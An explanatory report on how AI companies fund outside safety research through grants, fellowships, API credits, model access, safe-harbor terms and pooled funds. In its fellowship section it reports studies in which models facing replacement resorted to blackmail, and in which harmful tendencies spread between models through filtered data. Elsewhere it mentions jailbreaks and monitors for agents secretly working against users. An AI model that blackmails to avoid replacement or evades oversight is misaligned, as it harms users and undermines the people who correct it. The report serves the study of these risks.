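Of the 56 projects, 46 (82 percent) fell under a heading with "safety" in it, but the word is used broadly. In the first strand, many projects use AI to solve an ordinary security problem. David Wagner at Berkeley, for example, is working on AI that helps security staff read computer logs, while Vitaly Shmatikov at Cornell is studying how to protect AI agents from manipulation, a common topic in AI safety. The second strand is similarly mixed, with a study of how people in the Pacific report scams and several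 on the emotional harm that AI companions can do.

Going by titles alone, about seven projects in the first strand and six in the second clearly concern risks from AI systems. That makes 13 of 56, a little under a quarter, worth at most $1.3 million. Including work on AI literacy, deepfakes and governance could nearly double the number. Some projects may also contain more safety work than their titles suggest. Still, Google's *AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security* had invited work on AI safeguards, with alignment as an example, and no winning title mentions alignment.

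The earlier Trust & Safety strand had a similar slant. Most of its 21 projects dealt with misinformation, scams and online abuse. Only a few, such as a Rutgers study of whether models refuse requests unevenly, dealt with the behavior of AI models.

Google's *Application Companion* limits the 2026 awards to quantum computing, which leaves out safety. A professor who hired a student with a 2025 award therefore had no safety category to apply to a year later. Google still supported safety research in other ways. In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint call of up to $10 million with several other funders.

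Google's reviewers score the researchers' record, the quality of the proposal, its fit with Google's research interests and its agreement with the company's AI principles. Google alone decides who wins and how much they get. When Google pays an award as an unrestricted gift, the applicant's plan for sharing data is only a statement of intent. But when a project must use a particular Google product or method, recipients normally have to release their software and models as open source.

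Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also pays think tanks and universities to study AI policy. In April 2026 it announced $15 million, which brought its Digital Futures Fund to more than $35 million since 2023 (Johnson, 2026, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*). Security and governance is one of three themes, alongside jobs and infrastructure. Johnson didn't say how the money was split among them or how Google.org picked the recipients.

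### Microsoft and other developers

Microsoft Research started its main program for outside academics, Accelerating Foundation Models Research, in April 2023. Foundation models are large models suited to many tasks. The program's three stated aims are to align AI with human goals and values, improve interaction between people and AI, and speed up scientific discovery.

Microsoft reported 200 projects at universities in 15 countries, in fields that include health care, law and design. The total covers all three of the program's goals, so it isn't a count of safety projects. Researchers mainly received access to models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and some also received cash. In late 2023 Microsoft invited two-page proposals from minority-serving institutions, which are American colleges that enroll many students from minority groups. It offered $50,000 in unrestricted funding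 and $20,000 in Azure credits (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's *Announcing recipients of the AFMR Minority Serving Institutions grant* links the program to the company's pledge to support a US presidential order on safe AI.

The Microsoft Research Fellowship is a newer scheme for professors, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in many disciplines. Microsoft pays it as a single unrestricted gift to the researcher's university. The amount depends on where the university is, and the listings site Opportunities for Africans reports amounts of $47,000 for the United States and Canada, $27,000 for Europe, and $17,000 for Africa, India and several other regions. Microsoft accepted proposals for the 2026 fellowships until mid-December 2025 and planned to notify applicants in February 2026.

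Among smaller developers, Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 per grant, all of it in credits.

These figures don't cover Meta, Amazon, xAI or the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek. Those companies may well have similar awards. Meta's joint project with academics was a study of social media, so it is little evidence of how Meta funds AI safety.

### How the designs differ

All the programs below invited applications openly, though Anthropic asks for full wellbeing proposals only from applicants who pass a first round.

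| Program | Support | Topics | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, outside evaluations | Funding of unstated size, staff advice | Long list of priorities | Rolling review |
| Anthropic, wellbeing | Cash, model access, technical help | One subject | One deadline so far |
| Anthropic, Economic Futures | Awards of at least $1 million | Five priorities, others welcome | Fixed total of $200 million |
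| Google, academic awards | Up to $100,000 in 2025 | Strands that change between rounds | Yearly |
| Microsoft, foundation models | Azure credits, sometimes with cash | Three broad goals | Began in 2023 |
| Microsoft, fellowship | One gift of $17,000 to $47,000 | Many disciplines | One deadline for 2026 |

The size of an award largely determines who can use it. Google's $100,000 might support a doctoral student for a year or two, which suits a professor who already has a salary and a laboratory, but it wouldn't keep an independent nonprofit open. An Anthropic wellbeing grant could pay several clinicians and engineers, but applicants must already be able to manage that much money.

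A narrow call also makes it easier to see what a grant achieved. By 2027 anyone should be able to check whether Anthropic's $5 million produced working tests of user wellbeing. Google's awards are much harder to judge, because gifts have no required result and the projects have little in common. The advantage of a broad call is that researchers can propose risks the company hasn't thought of. Anthropic tries to get both advantages in its economic fund by listing priorities and accepting other ideas, but the $1 million minimum means an unusual idea needs the backing of a large institution.

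## Fellowships with mentors from the developer

Most of the larger grants go to institutions or to professors who already run a laboratory, but a fellowship can go to someone with no institutional affiliation or research record. Anthropic's program has run longer than OpenAI's, and Anthropic has published some figures on what its fellows did afterwards.

### From application to next job

For the Anthropic cohorts that began in May and July 2026, applicants went through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research. Constellation, an organization with a research center in Berkeley, California, ran this process for Anthropic. Applicants had to be fluent in the programming language Python, but they didn't need a doctorate or published papers. They also needed the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic sponsors visas for its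 employees but not for fellows.

Anthropic accepts about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applicants, according to an estimate from the online forum LessWrong that Larkin (2026) repeats in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*. The same estimate puts the acceptance rate for selective full-time programs in general at 3 to 10 percent.

The program then matches each fellow with a mentor and a project. Anthropic's researchers pitch ideas to the fellows, who each choose one and shape it with their mentor. This saves most of the months a newcomer can easily spend looking for a question worth answering. It also means fellows mostly work on problems Anthropic already considers important.

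Fellows then work full-time for four months, either remotely or from a shared workspace in Berkeley or London. In the 2026 cohorts, they received a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. They mainly use models that anyone can download or pay to use. They can therefore test how Anthropic's model, Claude, responds to prompts, as any customer can, but they usually can't examine its internal activity.

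The project should produce something public, typically a paper. Some fellows then get an extension or a job offer from Anthropic, although the company doesn't guarantee either.

Fellows count as outside researchers because Anthropic doesn't officially employ them. But when the company supplies the idea, the mentor and the money, the work is much closer to Anthropic's own research than a professor's grant-funded project is.

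### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic launched the program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with the first cohort due to start in March 2025. Its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and the company had concluded that talented engineers could contribute to safety research even if they were new to it. Anthropic offered the first fellows six months of support, with a weekly stipend of $2,100 and about $10,000 a month each for research costs. It wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a safety paper.

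By the second half of 2026, more than 200 people had taken part in Anthropic's fellowship. The company had cut it to four months and nearly doubled the weekly stipend. A shorter fellowship lets the company run more cohorts, but it gives fellows less time to recover from a failed experiment.

The range of topics has also grown. The first fellows could choose from five areas:

- Scalable oversight.
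- Adversarial robustness and AI control, which means keeping a model safe when someone attacks it or when the model itself may be working against its users.
- Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study how the fault develops.
- Interpretability.
- AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection.

Anthropic later added security as a fellowship subject, including defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks. For January 2027 it is also recruiting fellows in economics and policy, at $4,615 a week.

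Anthropic reported that over 80 percent of the first cohort produced papers and over 40 percent joined the company full-time. Both figures are high, but the cohort was small. If it had the planned 10 to 15 members, five to seven hires would be enough to exceed 40 percent.

The figures for the whole program are lower. Anthropic now reports that over 65 percent of fellows have published work from their fellowship and over 35 percent of past fellows have joined the company. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, and "produced papers" may include manuscripts not yet published, so the lower publication rate doesn't necessarily mean that the research got worse.

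#### What the fellows found

Researchers on one project discovered an effect they call subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers had carefully filtered the data. The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, so they could pass on a fault even after removing every visibly bad example.

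Another project, on agentic misalignment, tested 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When a model faced replacement, or its goal conflicted with the company's, it sometimes resorted to harmful behavior such as blackmail. The researchers designed these scenarios to stress-test the models, so the results don't indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they do show that the problem wasn't confined to one company's training methods.

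In interpretability, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked with mentors from Anthropic on software that draws attribution graphs, which partly reveal the internal steps a model took to reach an answer. Researchers can test whether a graph is right by changing one of its features and seeing whether the answer changes. The fellows released the software publicly, so anyone can use it on the models it supports.

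Anthropic has used some fellows' work directly in its products. One fellow, whom the company didn't employ at the time, developed a method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its safeguards should block. The method can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on only a handful of examples. Anthropic describes this work as a key component of its safeguards for models at AI Safety Level 3.

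### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its fellowship as a pilot on April 6, 2026. The Next Web notes that the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow, which reported that OpenAI had dissolved safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. OpenAI may have timed the announcement in response, but it had probably planned the program earlier, since the program already had dates, an application form and a workspace.

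The first fellowship runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI (2026) prioritized research on safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents, and severe misuse. The list is broader than Anthropic's original one, and OpenAI also invited applications from social scientists and privacy specialists. Like Anthropic, it puts research ability ahead of formal credentials.

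Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation's workspace in Berkeley, alongside fellows from other programs. One team at Constellation supports the OpenAI and Anthropic fellowships as well as Constellation's own, Astra. Fellows whose mentors work for competing companies may therefore sit near each other and compare results. This arrangement also makes Constellation important to several of the main routes into the field.

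Each fellow must produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or a dataset, by the end of the program. Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can't use the program to check how the company trains or monitors its unreleased models. Each fellow has a mentor, which allows much closer contact with the company than the office hours planned for the Superalignment student fellows.

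OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by July 25. By early December, more than halfway through the program, it had apparently not announced who the fellows were, how many it had chosen or what they were working on. It may be waiting until the research is finished.

### What a fellow costs

For a 2026 Anthropic fellow, the published amounts give a rough cost. Four months is about 17.3 weeks:

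- Stipend: 17.3 weeks at $3,850 comes to about $66,700.
- Computing: four months at $15,000 comes to $60,000.

The total is about $126,700. The table compares this with the first Anthropic cohort and with Astra and MATS, two programs that developers don't run. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* gives Astra's terms, and Larkin describes MATS, the largest technical safety research program.

| Program | Length | Stipend | Research budget | Total | Total per month |
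|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 6 months | $54,600 | $60,000 | $114,600 | $19,100 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 4 months | $66,700 | $60,000 | $126,700 | $31,700 |
| Astra | 5 months | $42,000 | $75,000 | $117,000 | $23,400 |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $24,000 | $39,000 | $14,100 |

Anthropic has shortened its fellowship by a third, but each fellow now costs it more. If each of the 200 fellows cost between $114,600 and $126,700, the company has set aside roughly $23 million to $25 million for them since early 2025, more than twice the amount of OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. It may have spent less, because fellows don't necessarily use their whole computing budget. OpenAI did not announce a stipend amount or cohort size for its own fellowship, so the cost of that program can't be reliably estimated in the same way.

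These totals leave out substantial costs. Anthropic also pays for benefits, workspaces and some other research expenses, and assessing thousands of applications takes staff time. MATS provides housing in Berkeley and catered meals, so its true cost is also well above $39,000.

The largest omission is probably the mentors' time. Anthropic recently opened a Residency, a similar program for professors, company founders and senior engineers, which pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. If a mentor costs about as much and spends half a day a week on each fellow, four months of mentoring costs $12,000 to $17,000 per fellow. This understates the loss, because experienced safety researchers are scarce and Anthropic can't simply hire more of them. A mentor with three fellows gives up a day and a half of their own research every week.

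### Training for the field or a long job trial

Anthropic's hiring figure could plausibly mean that the company is training people for the whole field and hiring some of them, or that the fellowship is an extended job trial that draws promising researchers into the company.

Anthropic's recruitment material gives some support to the view that the fellowship is a job trial. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was looking for people excited about full-time safety research "including after the Fellowship". For the 2026 cohorts, it also listed interest in a full-time role at Anthropic as a sign that an applicant might be a good fit. Someone who hoped to work for a university or a regulator afterwards could reasonably take this as discouragement. Anthropic also told applicants that over 40 percent of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer, though the share who joined also depends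 on how many accepted.

The program would be expensive if it were only for recruitment, though. If 35 percent of fellows join Anthropic and each fellow costs $126,700, the company spends about $360,000 per hire, roughly a year's pay at the Residency's lower rate. That might still be worthwhile in a competitive market for researchers. But Anthropic also gets papers, tools and safeguards for the money, many of which are available to the public.

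The fellows who didn't join Anthropic are evidence for the view that the program serves as training. Nearly two thirds of past fellows may have gone elsewhere, and Anthropic says it has helped "many more" fellows into full-time safety work at other organizations. Taken literally, that means more fellows went to other safety organizations than to Anthropic, but it could just mean that many others did. Anthropic gives no number and doesn't name the organizations.

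Even a fellow who joins Anthropic may be a gain for safety research, since the company says these hires work on safety full-time. It depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Hiring an engineer who would have kept building shopping websites adds a safety researcher, while hiring one who would have joined a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models leaves the total unchanged and means one fewer researcher outside the company. The hiring figure includes both kinds of hire without distinguishing between them.

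Good data on where fellows go afterward could settle much of this. For each cohort, Anthropic would need to publish how many fellows started, what they did before, how many offers it made, and where every fellow worked one and three years later. It would also help to know how many of those hired were still doing safety research and how many had moved to making models more capable.

The most informative comparison would be between fellows and applicants who reached the final interview but narrowly missed a place. The two groups probably have similar abilities and interests. If most of the rejected applicants returned to ordinary software jobs, the fellowship is bringing new people into the field. If most found safety work at universities and nonprofits anyway, while the fellows went to Anthropic, the program is mainly moving safety researchers into the company.

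Larkin reports that fellows from MATS, an independent program, also often join the large AI developers. If they do so about as often as Anthropic's fellows, a company-run program isn't what draws fellows to these jobs, and the pay and the chance to work on the strongest models may matter more.

Researchers collecting such data will have to check what each fellowship involves, because Anthropic now also uses fellowships for purposes other than safety research. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position pays experts in philosophy, law, economics and similar fields $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, or 1.5 to 2.5 times the stipend of a 2026 safety fellow. These fellows help test and improve Claude's reasoning in their subjects, with access to internal evaluation tools. Some may study AI safety, but much of the job is product development, so counting all of them as outside safety researchers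 would inflate the total.

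## API credits and access to models

Anthropic's fellows receive a computing budget along with their stipend. Researchers elsewhere can ask a developer for non-cash support, usually API credits. A few outsiders also get deeper access to a model. More credits let a researcher run more tests, but some tests require deeper access.

### Who can get credits

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year (*Researcher Access Program application*). An Anthropic fellow gets that much for computing every two days. Still, $1,000 can pay for a useful study. If a short test conversation costs five cents, it buys 20,000 of them. But if an AI agent's attempt at a long task costs $5, it buys only 200 attempts, which isn't many for comparing several models.

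According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need a current post at a university, a nonprofit that does research, or another research organization. OpenAI particularly wants to help people with little money. It reviews applications four times a year, checks that each project fits its priorities, and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credits. Someone who just misses the March review may wait until late July or August. Recipients can't take their credits to a new university, so a student who moves has to apply again.

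The program covers alignment and misuse, but also economics and user interface design. OpenAI's application portal also lists interpretability, including how models work "mechanistically". Interpretability is an odd fit because the credits pay only for publicly available models, and customers can't see those models' internal activity.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is narrower. It gives credits for safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority, and Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, according to the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a project by the Stanford research center CRFM to score developers' openness. Anthropic doesn't appear to publish a maximum award. It doesn't offer unreleased or experimental models through the program because so many people use it.

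Thinking Machines Lab's grants, announced in August 2026, are worth up to $50,000 each and buy something different. They pay for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download the numbers that determine how they behave. Thinking Machines Lab suggests several questions that researchers could hardly study by prompting alone:

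- Can training make a model better at defending computer systems without making it equally better at attacking them?
- Can a model's safeguards survive when someone else trains it further, whether by accident or to remove them?
- When does training on a narrow set of bad examples make a model behave badly in general?
- How much harm could a determined attacker do with a model after its release?

The company had recently released two open-weight models of its own, called Inkling and Inkling-Small, so the answers would be useful to it.

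Other credit schemes support science in general and should not be counted as safety funding. Anthropic's AI for Science program mainly serves biology. Its limit was $20,000 in May 2025 (University of British Columbia, *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications*, 2025) and has since risen to $50,000 per project (Anthropic, *Expanding support for scientists*). OpenAI's largest offer gives 100,000 academics free use of its advanced models through 2027 (Axios, *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* includes computer science, physics and mathematics among the eligible fields, but not psychology, although psychologists do much of the research on how chatbots affect people.

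### What $50,000 in credits costs the developer

A developer values credits at its list price, which includes its profit and overheads. An example with assumed figures shows how far the real cost can differ:

1. A developer gives a laboratory $50,000 in credits.
2. The laboratory uses 70 percent of them, or $35,000 at list price, before the project ends.
3. Computing costs the developer 40 percent of the list price, so it spends $14,000.

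In this case the developer can announce a $50,000 grant that costs it $14,000, or 28 percent of the announced amount. The cost could be lower if the work runs at night on otherwise idle machines, since the developer then pays for little beyond electricity. If the laboratory had planned to buy $10,000 of usage anyway, the developer would also lose $6,000 in profit on that sale, for a total cost of $20,000. If the developer's machines are already full, the laboratory's work displaces paying customers, and the cost approaches $35,000.

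Totals that mix cash and credits, such as the $1 million for OpenAI's first cybersecurity grants, are therefore hard to interpret, though the credits are no less useful to a laboratory that needs them.

Credits also tie a study to the donor's models. A student with only OpenAI credits could measure how much OpenAI's models flatter users, but couldn't compare them with competitors' models. If one developer gives far more credits than the others, researchers will probably examine its models more closely, which could make them seem more flawed than other companies' models.

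Repeating the study may also be difficult. OpenAI told Stanford CRFM that it gives at least three months' notice, and often six, before it removes a dated version of a model. Journals often take longer than that to review a paper, so its readers may be unable to run the same tests. Open-weight models mostly avoid this problem because researchers can keep a copy.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into three broad kinds. With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings or the ability to fine-tune it, and white-box access gives a full view of the internal workings. The table breaks these kinds into smaller steps, from least to most access.

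| Access | What the researcher can do | Research it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Prompt the released model | Bias, flattery, jailbreaks, effects on users |
| Reduced safeguards | Prompt a version that rarely refuses, or switch off its filters | Whether the model is able to help with something dangerous |
| Visible reasoning | Read the model's unedited working | Whether it is holding back or planning something harmful |
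| Fine-tuning | Train the model on the researcher's own data | Hidden abilities, and how easily safeguards wear off |
| Internal activations | See, and sometimes change, the model's internal activity | Interpretability, including signs of deception |
| Weights | Copy, run and alter the whole model | All of the above, without further permission |

Access to models with reduced safeguards matters most for research on weapons. If a released model won't explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. The difference is important because someone may later find a jailbreak that gets past the refusal. Developers can settle this by giving the tester access to a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic also lets some people in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards.

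Testers can also use the model's written reasoning to distinguish inability from refusal. OpenAI shows ordinary users only summaries of this reasoning, and told Stanford CRFM that it didn't want to make an "unaligned chain of thought" directly visible to users.

Prompting alone also misses rare behavior. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a researcher who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each next piece of text. With these, the researcher can calculate the probability of that answer directly.

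Full access to activations lets researchers look for behavior that no prompt has yet triggered. They might find a pattern of activity that appears when the model gives a false answer, then check whether it also appears during safety tests. A developer can provide full white-box access without handing over the weights by letting researchers send their instructions to a model that stays on the company's servers. But the company can then end the access at any time, which it couldn't do if researchers had downloaded the weights.

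#### Information and time

Useful access also depends on what evaluators learn about the model and how long they have to test it, both of which Charnock and colleagues consider alongside depth. A list of the model's safeguards helps a little, while full reports of the company's own tests let outsiders check its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that uses free tokens from developers, once received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results.

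The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for most evaluations to get at least 20 business days. Outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious faults but don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

They recommend matching access to the stakes. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while grey-box access would suit a large jump in ability and white-box access a release that depends on the evaluation's results. They believe these three levels correspond to the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". If regulators agreed, a company could give outsiders only black-box access and still call it best practice.

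*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that only some of 13 developers let outsiders assess their models before release. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a diverse set of outside testers.

### Why developers limit access

Security is the most direct reason for developers to limit access. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and full access to activations and to gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) might help someone reconstruct part of the model or even steal its weights. A leaked report on how to bypass a safety filter would also help attackers.

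The second concern is that people given access may misuse it. A helpful-only model would help an evaluator carry out a cyberattack as readily as it would help run a test. Anthropic has reported blocking researchers who used Claude for possible bioweapon research (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). Its Fable models block all professional biology queries, which also keeps out many legitimate scientists.

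Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information to detect competitors who train models on the outputs of American ones. A safety researcher who sends a model hundreds of thousands of similar prompts may look much like someone trying to copy it.

Supervising outside researchers takes staff time away from other work. Longer tests can delay a release, or the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer apply.

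Charnock and colleagues answer many of these objections with safeguards that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of evaluators' activity, and secure rooms on the company's premises. They add that developers already volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits of more access might outweigh the drawbacks. That argument is weaker, because a company that benefits from a week of black-box testing wouldn't necessarily benefit from giving evaluators access to its model's internals. The safeguards can't stop an evaluator who works for several developers from remembering what they learned at each.

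Still, the researchers have a strong case for more access when a company relies on their results. If a developer tells the public that outsiders found no dangerous ability, those outsiders must have had enough access to find one. A developer that won't give that access can still publish the test, but should describe how limited the testing was.

Governments can restrict access too. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign users certain models without a license, and the company withdrew Fable 5 from the public, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Some members of Project Glasswing, a closed cybersecurity program of about 200 organizations, could still use another advanced model, Mythos Preview. An outside researcher in the middle of a study using Fable 5 would have had to stop, though Fable models later returned to public use.

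### Access to records of use

Even access to a model's weights doesn't let researchers see how people use it. In spring 2026, Anthropic let METR, a laboratory at Stanford and another at Oxford study records of real conversations, according to its *Enabling independent research*. Each group chose its own questions and analyzed roughly 250,000 conversations from Claude's chatbot or its coding tool.

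The researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote a question, such as what kind of advice the user wanted, and Claude answered it for every conversation. Anthropic's software then grouped the answers and gave the researchers only the categories and percentages. The Stanford team found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo.

This method protects users' privacy but makes mistakes hard to spot. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody can read them to check. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams instead practiced on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat conversations are more casual than those with Claude, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories in the real data.

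Anthropic also removed or altered some categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5 percent of each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed. The company reviewed the findings only on a few grounds, such as privacy and accuracy, and released the combined data from all three projects. It hasn't yet decided whether to expand the pilot, which was slow and took a lot of staff time.

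### Testing without an agreement

Many researchers have no agreement with the developer and open an ordinary account. They have to accept the same terms as any customer, and those terms often forbid what a safety test involves, such as asking a model to help with a scam to see whether it will.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned that researchers avoid testing AI models for fear of losing their accounts or being sued. In a summary of the same title for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they noted that companies often explain little about how they enforce their terms and have no formal process for appealing a suspension. They proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers for testing models in good faith (a legal safe harbor) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbor).

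Researchers seem much more likely to be banned than sued, because a company can suspend an account in seconds without going to court. A lawsuit would be worse, but a doctoral student who loses access halfway through a project may have to abandon it.

OpenAI's credits don't come with this protection. Recipients must still follow its usage policies, and OpenAI tells anyone who thinks their safety research led to a ban to appeal through its help center. A company can therefore suspend the account of a researcher whose study it is funding, probably because its automated monitoring can't distinguish a test from an attack.

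*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI and found large differences in how strict and specific they were. A study that compares all five companies' models therefore has to satisfy five sets of rules. Researchers in security, psychology and computational social science faced particular complications.

American law offers researchers some protection, but mostly for computer security work. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. It may not cover someone who shows that a chatbot gives worse advice to women, for example, because that is less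 clearly security research than breaking into a server to expose a weakness.

There is little public evidence of how often these risks stop research. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of deterred research would help the campaign for legal protection. Such examples are hard to collect because researchers who drop an idea out of caution rarely publish anything about it.

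#### Who has adopted a safe harbor

In February 2025 no major developer offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). Several now have partial versions:

- OpenAI promises not to sue people who follow the rules of its bug bounty, which pays $200 to $20,000 for reports of security flaws. But the bounty excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what a model writes, and Stanford CRFM found it unclear whether the promise covers research on them.
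- Anthropic makes a similar promise to people it judges, "in our sole determination", to have acted in good faith. It excludes tests of the model itself.
- Google changed the terms of its coding tool, Antigravity, after a developer's suspension caused an outcry. Users who break the tool's rules now lose access only to the tool and not to their whole Google account, reports Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*. This makes a ban less costly, but Google can still impose one.

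Stanford CRFM gave both OpenAI and Anthropic full marks for safe harbor in its index. Companies earn these marks for disclosing their policy, even if it protects almost nobody, so full marks do not show that researchers are protected.

HackerOne published a broader version, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, in January 2026. Companies that adopt the statement exempt good-faith AI research from any of their terms that would interfere with it, and promise not to take legal action. They also agree to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim over authorized work, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a bank adopted it for a chatbot built on Claude, a researcher who tested the chatbot might still be breaking Anthropic's terms.

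CyberScoop named no companies that had adopted the framework at its launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to its request for comment. It is unclear whether any frontier developer has adopted it since.

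## Funds pooled by several companies

Even a developer that promised never to ban or sue researchers could still stop funding them. Pooled funds reduce this risk by putting an administrator between the companies and the researchers. They usually work like this:

1. Several companies, often joined by philanthropies or governments, agree on a broad subject and pay into the fund.
2. An administrator separate from the companies publishes a call for proposals.
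3. Experts score the proposals against published criteria.
4. The administrator or a selection board picks the grantees.

If a laboratory funded by a pool of several companies publishes an unflattering study of Claude, Anthropic alone can't block its next grant. A pool can also pay for work that no company would want to fund by itself, such as a test that all its competitors could use. The companies keep some influence because they agree on the subject beforehand and can decline to contribute again when the money runs out.

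### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropies also contributed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum, an industry association that the same four companies founded, doesn't publish each contributor's share.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund at first. Its first grants, in 2024, went to researchers the fund had approached, for work on new ways to test frontier models. The fund supported research only on deployed models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This restriction helps researchers stay independent, since they can study a deployed model through an ordinary account without asking its developer for special access. But they can't use the money to check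 a model before its release, when a serious fault would be easiest to contain.

Meridian opened the second round to all eligible applicants. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for proposals on cybersecurity, offered between $350,000 and $600,000 for projects of up to a year. It covered questions such as whether AI can find and exploit new security flaws, and how much a model helps people attack or defend computer systems. Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy and plan how other researchers would check their work. Meridian also told them that the fund was independent of its funders, which included OpenAI, and that criticizing those funders wouldn't rule out a grant.

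Proposals were due on January 20, 2025. In June, before anyone had announced the winners, Meridian said it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund.

The Forum named 11 grantees in December 2025, almost eleven months after the deadline. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5 million in total, an average of about $455,000 each (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors meant to detect AI agents secretly working against their users, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

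#### What the new administrator changes

Someone who wants funding to show that a company's safeguards fail must now apply to the Forum, an association that the company helped to found. The Forum's staff may judge the proposal fairly, and the company's own staff may never see it. But Meridian could ignore the companies' wishes more easily, because it didn't exist to represent them. Applicants may also censor themselves if they expect the Forum to prefer friendlier projects, even if it doesn't.

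An unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's transition notice presents the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. It could be, because the Forum may know which problems the companies' safety teams are stuck on and could help get useful results into their products. The Forum might therefore be a reasonable administrator for a fund meant mainly to produce research that gets used, but a fund meant to check the companies' claims needs more independence from them.

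Several of the winning projects could produce results that embarrass a developer, but the 11 grants are weak evidence of how the Forum will behave. Meridian wrote the cybersecurity call and its criteria, and the deadline for proposals passed while it was still in charge. The Forum said in its announcement that there was a rigorous review process, but did not say whether Meridian or the Forum made the final choices.

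The Forum's next grants will be better evidence. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. The Forum, which is the companies' own association, will presumably decide which bottlenecks are urgent, and it hasn't announced another open call.

There is no sign that anyone has added to the fund since four of the richest AI developers set it up more than two years ago. The Forum gave its size as "over $10 million" both at the start and in December 2025, and has announced no new contributions. An older version of the fund's web page invited researchers to register their interest in future rounds, but the current page mentions only the remaining money. The second round cost more than $5 million and the first used some of the rest, so probably a few million dollars at most remain.

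### The Alignment Project

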